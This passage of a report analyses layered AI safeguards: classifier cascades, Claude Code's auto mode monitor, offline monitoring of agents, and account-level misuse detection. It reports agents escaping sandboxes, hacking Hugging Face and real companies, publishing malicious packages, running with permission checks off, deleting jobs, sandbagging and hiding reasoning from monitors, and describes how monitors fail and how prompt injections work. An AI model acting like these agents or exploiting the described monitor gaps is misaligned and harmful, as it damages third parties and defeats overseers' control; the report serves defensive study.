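This is why the 0.75% in the worked example cannot come from a test on ordinary traffic. The first stage has already flagged the harmless exchanges that reach the second. Suppose the second stage, running alone, would wrongly flag 0.1% of all harmless traffic, or 1,000 exchanges a day. If its errors are independent of the first stage's, the full cascade would wrongly flag about 55 of those exchanges. If the first stage also flags all 1,000, the cascade would wrongly flag all of them.

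Dependence between the stages also limits what a company gains by lowering the first threshold. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among cases that the first called negative. The extra harmful cases that a lower threshold sends to the second stage are therefore likely to be hard for that stage to detect too.

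*When in Doubt, Cascade* (Nagireddy, Ghosh and colleagues at IBM, 2024) provides a small test of the product rule in social bias detection. The first model often flagged text that quoted a prejudice in order to reject it, so a second model, run only on flagged text, judged whether the text expressed the prejudice or merely mentioned it. The larger test set had 10,396 texts, half hate speech and half replies countering it. For a pair of small models with recalls of 98.2% and 94.9%, the combined recall would be 93.2% if their errors were independent. The cascade's actual recall was 93.3%.

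The paper's main result came from a larger pair.

| | Harmless texts wrongly flagged | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 82.4% | 5.0% |
| Second model alone | 36.6% | 4.1% |
| Cascade | 32.7% | 8.3% |

Most of the fall in false positives that Nagireddy and colleagues emphasise, from 82% to 33%, comes from the second model, which did nearly as well alone. Compared with the second model alone, the cascade lowered the false-positive rate by about four percentage points and raised the miss rate by about four. (The average error that the paper gives for the cascade does not match its two parts, so one of the figures may be wrong.) The cascade also did not save computation on this test. The first model flagged about 89% of the texts, and the two models were the same size, so running both took nearly twice as much computation as running the second on everything. The cascade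 would make more sense on ordinary traffic if the first model flagged little of it.

Near-independence like that of IBM's small pair can't be relied on. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. AI-written programs also tend to fail together. In a later study by Nogueira and colleagues, a majority vote among programs from five models achieved less than half the reliability gain that independent errors would have allowed. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a finding that models from different vendors agree on a majority of the cases that both get wrong, so buying the second stage from another company does not guarantee different mistakes.

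The direct remedy is to run both stages on the same labelled cases and count how often they fail together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) lists several statistics for measuring this, including the double-fault rate, which is the share of cases that both stages get wrong. These statistics predict a combination's accuracy imperfectly, so the combination itself still needs to be tested.

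### Setting thresholds under a budget

A company may have a limit on computation, a limit on false alarms, or both. The computing limit determines how much the first stage can escalate. If B is the permitted cost per exchange, the cost formula gives

e = (B − c₁) ÷ c₂

Suppose a company budgets 6% of what it would spend running the second stage on all traffic, and the first stage uses 0.5%. The company can then escalate 5.5% of exchanges, so it sets the first threshold at the score that 5.5% of ordinary traffic exceeds. It then ranks the escalated exchanges by their second-stage score and sets the second threshold where the number of flags reaches the most its users or reviewers can tolerate, say 500 a day. The company needs labelled examples of harm only to measure the resulting recall, not to set either threshold.

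For the two-classifier cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the second threshold so that the second classifier alone would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They set the first threshold based on the attacks it had to catch, and this determined the escalation rate.

A system with several escalation points has to divide its budget among them. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derived the condition for the best division. The expected gain from escalating one more borderline case, divided by the expected cost of all later handling of that case, should be the same at every threshold. If an extra dollar spent on escalation from the first stage catches two harmful cases and an extra dollar at the second stage catches five, moving money from the first to the second catches more at the same total cost. The gains shrink as escalation extends to less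 suspicious cases, so moving money stops helping once the two ratios are equal.

Bouchard tested question-answering cascades in which a cheap model escalated a question when it was unsure of its answer. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model available for the same money. Allowing more than two models did not improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and improved it by at most 0.43 points in the others. In simulations, a third model helped when the confidence score reflected only whether the current model was right. The gain disappeared when the score also reflected difficulty that all the models shared, because the cascade then escalated many questions that the later models also got wrong. In harm detection, positives are much rarer and misses are more serious, so these numbers may not apply, but shared difficulty would limit the benefit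 of a third classifier for the same reason.

A developer can also weight each kind of error and choose the thresholds that minimise the weighted total, instead of working to a fixed budget. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Because the weights apply to rates, the effect of a single error also depends on how much traffic of that type there is. In the worked example, one miss raises the miss rate by 1/100, while one false alarm raises the false-alarm rate by 1/999,900. A single miss therefore adds about as much to the total as 1,000 false alarms, even though the weight on false alarms is ten times as large.

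Escalating more cases can increase errors, even if cost is ignored. In the Gemini tests, error began to rise again once the probe sent more than about 8% of prompts to the large model, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found a similar pattern in cascades that began with their strongest model. Escalating that model's least confident 20% to 30% of cases improved accuracy for three types of error, but escalating many more reduced it. For a fourth type, any escalation reduced accuracy. A later stage can overturn correct verdicts as well as wrong ones, and beyond some point it overturns more correct verdicts than wrong ones.

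### Block, allow or escalate

The two thresholds of the Gemini cascade are an example of a three-way rule, which lets a stage settle the clear cases at both extremes. GuardChain, a system for detecting jailbreaks by Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, applies such a rule to a score *s* between 0 and 1:

block if s > 0.65

allow if s < 0.35

escalate otherwise

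The two limits are 0.35 and 0.65, and their distance from 0.5 controls how much the stage passes on. GuardChain has three stages: a list of text patterns; a classifier based on word and character frequencies, which runs on an ordinary processor; and Mamba-130M, a small neural network that needs a graphics processor.

A wider margin means more escalations and fewer misses. With one of the simple classifiers in the middle stage and a margin of 0.15, the system sent less than 8% of prompts to the neural network and missed less than 4% of attacks. These prompts came from the same sources as the training data. Widening the margin also raised escalation and accuracy on attacks that the researchers disguised with misspellings and odd characters.

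Attacks from unfamiliar sources were much harder to detect. The first two stages together passed 2,307 of 3,196 such attacks as safe, or 72%. With the neural network added, the system still missed 1,910 attacks at a margin of 0.15 and about 69% of the attacks at a margin of 0.05. The network alone caught 97.5% of the attacks, but it also flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts in the test. Most of the 1,910 missed attacks never reached the network, because the middle classifier gave almost no weight to words absent from its training data and so classified the attacks as harmless with high confidence. Majhi and colleagues call this confident miscalibration and apply the term to all 2,307 attacks, but the network caught 397 of those at the 0.15 margin, so at most 60% of the attacks failed to reach it.

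Escalating uncertain cases helps only if the classifier is uncertain when it is wrong. A company can guard against confident mistakes by sending the next stage a random sample of cases the classifier scored as safe, or by escalating anything that looks unlike the training data.

Letting an early stage block prompts can also worsen the system's overall performance. On familiar prompts, the middle classifier alone had an F1 score of 0.968 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), while the full system scored 0.911. The score dropped as soon as the text patterns were placed in front of the classifier, because their verdicts on about 18% of prompts were final and later stages could not correct mistakes. A uniform margin can also cause too many escalations. When the researchers applied the same rule to toxic language, for which the classifier's best threshold was 0.15 instead of 0.5,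 it escalated 99.5% of cases.

The case for combining these stages rests partly on the finding that one simple classifier and the neural network made mostly different errors on familiar prompts, with only 23% overlapping. They still failed together several times as often as chance would predict, although the paper describes the failures as disjoint. Each model was wrong on only about 4% of prompts, so independent errors would have overlapped by 2% to 4%, depending on how one counts.

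Other tests of three-way rules have found modest benefits. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) simulated one for checking agents' actions before they run. The rule clearly beat a fixed check in only two of six settings, at 12% to 23% extra cost, even though its thresholds were tuned on the test data, which inflates its measured performance.

### Averaging the scores instead of gating

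In a simple cascade, the first stage's score only decides whether to escalate. Anthropic's 2026 system adds 0.55 times the first-stage probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's, so the probe's score can also change the verdict.

| Probe's score | Classifier's score | Verdict from the classifier alone | Weighted sum | Verdict from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | Allow | 1.75 | Block |
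| 0.2 | 1.5 | Block | 0.785 | Allow |

Strong evidence from the probe can outweigh mild doubt from the classifier, and a barely suspicious probe score can allow an exchange that the classifier alone would have blocked.

Averaging helps because random errors partly cancel. If two scores have errors of equal typical size σ and correlation ρ, the error of their plain average has size

σ × √[(1 + ρ) ÷ 2]

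If two scores each have an error with standard deviation σ, the error of their average has standard deviation 0.71σ when the errors are independent. When the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.95σ, so the second score adds almost nothing. For this reason, it mattered that Anthropic's probe and classifier ranked exchanges less similarly than two separate classifiers did. On a fixed collection of attacks, a cascade that averaged their scores let fewer through than the classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the computation. Averaging cannot help with exchanges that the probe doesn't escalate, because the classifier never scores them.

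### Cheap first stages and the risk of a targeted attack

Most of the evidence that a first stage using almost no extra compute can work comes from an earlier Anthropic study. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) kept the second stage fixed, as a classifier as large as the guarded model, and varied the first. The candidates included separate classifiers using 0.6% to 25% as much compute as the large one, probes using about 0.1%, and a copy of the guarded model with only its last layer retrained, using about 4%. (The last two figures are illustrative because the true ones are confidential.) All the candidates read only the prompt. They were trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons, and tested on about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 that people had written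 while attacking an earlier system.

The usual measure of a classifier's quality is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It is poorly suited to this purpose because half of the area comes from false positive rates above 50%, which no company would accept. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had an average AUROC above 0.91, but we can't tell from that figure how many cases they would catch at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore used a log-space AUROC, which covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and spaces them logarithmically, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

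By this measure, the best first stages were the retrained layer and a probe that kept a running average of its scores. Either one reduced compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. By the formula, a first stage that uses 0.1% of the large classifier's compute can escalate up to 9.9% of harmless prompts before the total exceeds 10%, while one that uses 4.25% can escalate only 5.75%. Where the total had to stay below 5%, the probe was the better choice.

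The cascade was often slightly better than the large classifier alone, even though the weaker first stage could only reduce the number of cases the large classifier received. The researchers attribute this to uncorrelated errors. For example, a large classifier might catch 90 of 100 harmful prompts and wrongly flag 1,000 harmless ones. If a weak first stage escalated 99% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones, and its errors were independent of the large classifier's, the cascade would catch about 89 harmful prompts and raise 200 false alarms. Lowering the large classifier's threshold until false alarms return to 1,000 may well catch more additional harmful prompts than the one lost.

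Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that this gain may not survive an attacker who targets the weaker stage. Their test prompts came from people who were attacking other classifiers on other models and knew nothing of these probes. When both stages must flag, an attacker needs to fool only one of them, and the one that uses less compute is probably easier to fool. If either flag were enough, the attacker would have to fool both, but both stages would have to run on everything, and their false alarms would add up.

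In the worked example, suppose attackers learned to get half of all harmful exchanges past the first stage. The cascade would catch 45 a day instead of 85, and even a perfect second stage would raise that only to 50. Total flags would fall by only 8%, from about 497 to 457, because most were already false alarms, and a drop that small is easy to mistake for ordinary variation.

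## Monitoring AI agents that take actions

An agent's output is often an action, such as running a command, changing a file or sending a message, rather than text. A command can do damage as soon as it runs, whereas a harmful answer does damage only if somebody uses it. Agent transcripts are also much longer, since an agent may work for over a day and take more than a thousand actions, only a few of which matter.

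Most agents write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor can use both a step and the agent's stated reasons for it as evidence.

Harm often comes from an agent that is trying to help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes four causes. The agent may understand the request but do more than the user would approve, or it may misjudge what an action will affect. It may follow instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page, which is called prompt injection. Or it may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it was not seeing in practice at the time. Anthropic's agents have deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction and tried to change the structure of a live database.

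### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that they stopped paying close attention to them. The main alternative was a setting that skipped every check. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a middle option, released as a research preview in March 2026, in which a monitor decides for the user.

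Many actions never reach the monitor. Fixed rules let the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review and undo changes. Shell commands, web requests, changes elsewhere on the computer and most other actions go to the monitor, which is Claude Sonnet 4.6 with written instructions. Auto mode suspends any permission so broad that it would let the agent run arbitrary code, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise bypass the monitor.

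The first stage answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the same model receives the same input with a different final instruction, to reason step by step, and its second verdict decides whether the action runs. The second stage can reuse most of the first stage's computation because the two inputs are nearly identical.

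Under its instructions, the monitor must assess the real effect of an action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the monitor has to evaluate the script's contents. Any action the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it.

The monitor receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands the agent sends to its software tools. Anthropic removes the agent's prose because it might contain a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user had already agreed. It also removes the tools' results because prompt injections arrive in them. The monitor can usually detect a harmful action without the results. For example, if a web page contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address and the agent follows it, the tool call conflicts with the user's request, and the monitor can detect that without reading the page.

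Anthropic tested other arrangements and found that adding the prose and the tool results made the monitor worse at catching overeager actions. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. Under the chosen arrangement, if an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the monitor can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or invented it.

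Two further checks cover what this monitor does not receive. A probe scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them. When an agent delegates work to a second agent, the monitor first checks the assignment, because the first agent's instructions appear in the second agent's transcript as if a user had written them. The monitor then checks the second agent's actions before the results go back to the first agent.

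### What auto mode gets wrong

Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

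The second stage clears about 95% of the harmless actions that reach it, but it also clears about 11% of the overeager ones. The second stage, which reasons, therefore misses more real overeager actions than the first, which gives a one-word verdict. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the monitor would treat this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

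At a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that submits 200 actions to the monitor has about a 55% chance of at least one mistaken block, if errors are independent. Auto mode therefore lets the agent continue after a block, giving it the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without trying to get around the decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the process if the agent is running unattended.

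Whether auto mode improves on human approval depends on how carefully people review requests. By August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, users were approving 97% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which a research company replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

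The testers were not working on their own code, and people who were might do better. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier to catch than real overeager actions, where the hard part is judging what the user had agreed to. The experiment is good evidence that routine approval catches very little. It doesn't show that auto mode can replace a careful reviewer, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

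### Offline monitoring of a company's own agents

AI companies use agents heavily in their own research, where a harmful action could corrupt safety experiments or put a hidden flaw into important code. Anthropic checks its own agents mainly after they act. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes two monitors, both based on Claude Opus 4.6.

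One monitor reads only what the agent produced, including its reasoning. For most employees, it covers everything from the most common agent programs and 5% of other output that shows signs of tool use. The other monitor also reads the prompt, which makes it more expensive to run. It checks a 25% sample of actions from the common programs, 0.2% of other traffic that shows signs of tool use, and anything the first monitor flagged. The 25% sample still includes at least one action from most long transcripts. For a transcript with ten actions, the chance is 94%.

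Later filters discard about 95% of the second monitor's flags and summarise the rest. Researchers then read about 50 transcripts a week across both monitors. They post anything strange to the company's internal messaging system, where staff decide how much effort to spend investigating it. Anthropic had not evaluated how well these investigations worked.

It did test the second monitor with and without reasoning before the verdict. The version in use was the one that reasons.

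| Test material | Flagged without reasoning | Flagged with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Sabotage attempts from the SHADE-Arena benchmark, by agents that reason | 94% | 97% |
| Difficult cases from the MonitorBench benchmark | 90% | 87% |
| The same cases after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | 68% | 63% |
| The same cases with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 5% | 32% |
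| Best attack strategy found by a human tester | about 0% | about 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

Length lowers the monitor's performance much more than difficulty does. The fifth row exaggerates the problem, because in practice the monitor runs many times during one transcript and its input rarely includes so much text after the harmful step. The fourth row is closer to normal conditions, though the benchmark has only 20 cases.

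The tester in the sixth row worked for METR, an independent evaluator, and spent three weeks attacking the system. Anthropic accepted that some strategies would defeat the monitor and relied on the model not knowing them, an approach it says depends to a significant extent on "security by obscurity". It acknowledges that this protection would be weaker if an earlier model or a skilled attacker had planted information about those strategies in the training data.

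Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would probably attack more than once, which would give the monitor several chances. Suppose a model attacks with probability *p* on each of *n* good opportunities. Then

P(exactly one attack) = n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1)

The probability of exactly one attack is highest when p = 1/n, where it is about 37% for large *n*. In the other 63% of cases, the model attacks either never or at least twice, but most of these cases have no attack. Among the cases with at least one attack, 58% have exactly one, and this share rises as attacks become rarer. The argument therefore works for a model that attacks often and fails for one that attacks very rarely.

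The later filters also had a weakness. Anthropic tested them by inserting five staged attacks into a day's traffic, and the filters passed on four. Anthropic regularly changed the filters without measuring the effect on recall. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but neither reached a researcher through this system, probably because the filters focused on the most catastrophic risks.

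ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next report, describes a later incident in which no flag was raised. Outdated instructions led an agent to start other agents with permission checks switched off. These agents also ran outside the monitoring, so when one of them deleted a large number of jobs, staff learned of it from the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

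The largest gap was in training and testing. The April system did not cover reinforcement learning, which had separate monitors, or most evaluations. Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations thousands of times, with the safeguards off so they can find out what a model can do. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the most serious incidents of 2026 began during training or testing.

### OpenAI's monitoring and the Hugging Face intrusion

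In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, during a cybersecurity evaluation. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, to look for material that would help them complete their tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool had already raised an alert on June 27 about an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and found that agents were using a software package server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

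A second alert on July 5 led OpenAI to take the compromised server offline and fix the flaw. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. The next day, agents began getting around the new restrictions, and they compromised parts of Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19. The incident response leads had not understood how significant the message board was. A more sensitive detector would have made little difference to the June decision, because the responders already had the relevant facts.

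OpenAI has since begun monitoring agents' reasoning, tools and actions much more closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). By September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company was monitoring complete internal transcripts of Astra and similar models, including the reasoning. It had also extended a parallel system to all external use of Astra that involves tools, which requires significant computation. Universal coverage removes the sampling gaps of Anthropic's April system, but the overview gives no catch rates to compare with Anthropic's.

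OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a counterpart to auto mode called Auto-review. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester that Anthropic commissioned, attempted 720 prompt injections against each of several models. With Auto-review on, 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 19.03% when Codex had full access. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but this shows little about auto mode's effect, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models without it.

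### The search through Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own evaluations. To finish quickly, it had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. On July 30, it reported three incidents.

All three incidents occurred in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but the outside company that built the exercises had misconfigured them and left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. An internal research model broke into another organisation's system and stopped after identifying the system as real.

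Claude Mythos 5 published a package containing malicious code on PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

The search did not cover every relevant transcript. In August, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic found another set of evaluations with internet access. One contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine. The model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software kept it running.

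Anthropic's next search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, instead of only those it had decided in advance could contain a problem. They included evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training runs and the logs of subordinate agents. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. Anthropic reported in September that the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

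The first stage could be simple because an agent can hardly attack a system on the internet without some address appearing in the record. OpenAI's biology topic classifier relies on the same principle. But finding all four known incidents is a weak test of recall, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16.

### Replaying the incidents

Anthropic next tested whether its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. The most successful was a live monitor it had built in August for evaluations. When a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, this monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic had designed it in response to these incidents, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle a different kind of failure.

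The misuse classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would also have stopped all three runs within the first 7,000 tokens. They reacted to the instructions, which described a hacking exercise, and would have stopped a properly isolated exercise just as quickly, so Anthropic doesn't use them in such evaluations.

Auto mode and the offline monitor were more informative because neither was designed for these incidents. The offline monitor, by then based on Claude Opus 4.8, normally reads the agent's reasoning, but Anthropic also tried it without that reasoning.

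| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would block | Offline monitor with the agent's reasoning | Offline monitor without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% during the attack | No result reported |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident | Flagged nothing |

Anthropic concluded that auto mode would have stopped the first two attacks. In a few trials where the run continued after a block, Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company. Auto mode mostly failed on the third incident. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the run looked like an ordinary exercise, and the monitor had instructions not to block intended parts of such exercises.

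The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the most serious of the three. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated, and the monitor treated the activity as allowed for that reason. A 1% flag rate matches the April version's rate on ordinary internal traffic, so this run would not have stood out.

### What a monitor should read

Mythos 5's tool results contained the evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic showed these results one at a time to other copies of the same model, which judged that 79% of them came from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly recognised this in its reasoning after only about 1% of actions. A monitor that reads the whole transcript sees both the evidence and the agent's interpretation of it, which can mislead the monitor even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic found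 no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

Removing the reasoning from every check would cause monitors to miss other harms. In the research model's incident, the commands and their results did not make the harm clear, and the monitor caught it only because the model noticed it and wrote about it. Together, the two incidents are a reason to run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and to escalate a case if either flags it. The two monitors' false alarms would add up, but offline they take up reviewers' time without interrupting anyone's work. In Anthropic's April system, both monitors read the agent's reasoning, so the same misleading account could have affected both.

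Designers face a similar choice about whether to show the monitor tool results. Auto mode excludes them to keep out planted instructions. It still blocked most of Mythos 5's actions, since it could block an action without determining whether the target was real. A monitor that must determine whether harm occurred needs the results, so it also needs some other protection against prompt injection.

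Neither choice deals with a false statement in the instructions. The claim that there was no internet access came from the evaluation's prompt, before Mythos 5 began reasoning. A monitor can check such a claim only against information outside the transcript, such as a record of network connections.

Anthropic has moved auto mode in this direction. After Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, found attacks that got past the monitor, Anthropic gave the monitor more facts about the agent's surroundings, including whether a code repository is public. These facts do not depend on the agent's account of what it is doing. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never received, the updated monitor caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

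An agent's reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control what it wrote in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. (Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning could make this worse, by teaching it to hide its intentions.)

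In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI interprets this as better alignment, and its other tests support this. But if the monitor relied on the models' reasoning, some of the drop could also be because Astra reveals less in its reasoning.

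## Finding misuse spread over many conversations

The checks described so far examine one exchange or one agent's transcript at a time, but some misuse is visible only across many. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, early 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. The request may be identical in both cases, so a monitor can identify the fraud only from the number of clicks and the pages they land on.

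A user can also split a forbidden task into parts that each look like ordinary work, or ask something slightly suspicious every day without ever crossing a threshold. Other operations are too large to fit in one conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an espionage campaign from late 2025 in which Claude Code did most of the work in attempts to break into roughly thirty organisations. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a later operation against about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A monitor that read only a later session might find a login with a valid password but no sign that the password was stolen.

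Besides hacking, such operations have included scams, surveillance and influence campaigns, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers those the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

### From conversations to accounts

Offline analysis of many conversations usually has four steps.

1. A model reduces each conversation to a short summary or a few labels, because a month of one account's traffic is far too long for a model to read at once.
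2. Software groups the results by account, organisation or topic.
3. A model or a simple count ranks the groups by how harmful they look.
4. A person examines the groups at the top and goes back to the original conversations to confirm the harm.

Grouping conversations by account helps because weak evidence accumulates. Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts with 20 conversations a day each, and criminals control ten of them. A detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. It flags only 20% of the criminals' conversations, because each looks nearly harmless. Reviewers open any account that collects three or more flags in a day.

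| | Ordinary accounts | Criminals' accounts | Share that is misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged conversations | 19,998 | 40 | 0.2% |
| Accounts with three or more flags | about 100 | about 8 | 7% |

A detector that misses four out of five bad conversations can therefore find about eight of the ten bad accounts, and reviewers open 108 accounts instead of 20,000 conversations.

This calculation assumes that false alarms occur at random, but in practice they cluster. A security firm or a microbiology laboratory does similar work every day, so it keeps setting off the same false alarm. If all the false flags came from 1% of the ordinary accounts, reviewers would have to open 1,000 ordinary accounts, and misuse would make up less than 1% of the accounts they opened.

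A large customer's false flags can hide one employee's misuse. A company with 10,000 conversations a day gets about 100 false flags, give or take ten. A criminal employee with 20 conversations adds about four more, too few to stand out from that variation. Grouping by individual user would expose the employee, but the provider may not know which person at a customer sent a request. An operation that uses many accounts is also hard to detect, because each account has only a few of the flags. To find it, the provider has to group conversations by topic or by some other sign that the accounts belong together.

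### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic developed hierarchical summarisation for the October 2024 launch of computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The company expected some spam and fraud but did not know what else people would try. Ordinary classifiers were a poor fit because they look for harms that someone has already listed and reduce each exchange to a number. If every click in a click farm scores near zero, adding up the scores does not reveal the click farm.

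The system that Sumers and colleagues built instead keeps a description of each exchange. A model summarizes the whole exchange, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens. Each summary has fixed parts, including what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the languages used. A model is then given a second prompt containing many summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. With 200 summaries of 300 tokens each, the model reads 60,000 tokens instead of originals that could run to 20 million or more.

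The report breaks the user's activity into types, analyses the possible harms and cites representative exchanges. It assigns a harm tier based on definitions and examples in the prompt, and the tier determines which reports go to a person. The prompt includes an instruction to flag plainly harmful use even if no definition covers it. The system flagged attempts to buy precursors and components for explosives, which the definitions had not mentioned.

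Staff compared summaries of single exchanges, from both red-teaming and real traffic, with the originals. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough, including those with minor defects. But they rated completeness one exchange at a time. A detail that hardly matters in one exchange, such as the address of the page the user wanted clicked, may reveal a pattern across a thousand exchanges.

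Reports on a user's overall pattern are harder to check. A reviewer read each report and, if it suggested a violation, opened the cited exchanges and a random sample of others, in case the citations covered only exchanges that supported the report's conclusion. The team calculated precision and recall from the reviewers' judgements and adjusted the prompt to improve both. This procedure tests precision much better than recall, because reviewers did not check harmless-looking reports against the original exchanges in the same way.

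Apart from activity by known red-teamers, the most harmful behaviour the system found in early use was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Claude regularly refused the worse requests, and computer use was still new and fairly limited.

Anthropic's Clio system also summarises conversations, but it groups them by similarity across many users. It shows what people are doing with the model, whereas hierarchical summarisation examines one user in depth and flags potential harm. The two methods should miss different kinds of misuse. Clustering by content could reveal fifty accounts producing the same fake reviews, even if each account's history looked unremarkable. One person's unusual project would probably go unnoticed in a large cluster of similar, legitimate work, and a report on that person's account would have a better chance of finding it.

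Summarising traffic does not make it anonymous. Anthropic applies the same access controls to the summaries as to the original conversations, and only its Safeguards team uses hierarchical summarisation.

### Self-assessment

Hierarchical summarisation needs a model to read every conversation a second time. Self-assessment, which Zhang and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in October 2026, gives the job to the model that has just had the conversation. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction, something like "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude returns a compact assessment with five parts:

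- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
- the type of harm
- a priority score for human review
- whether Claude refused
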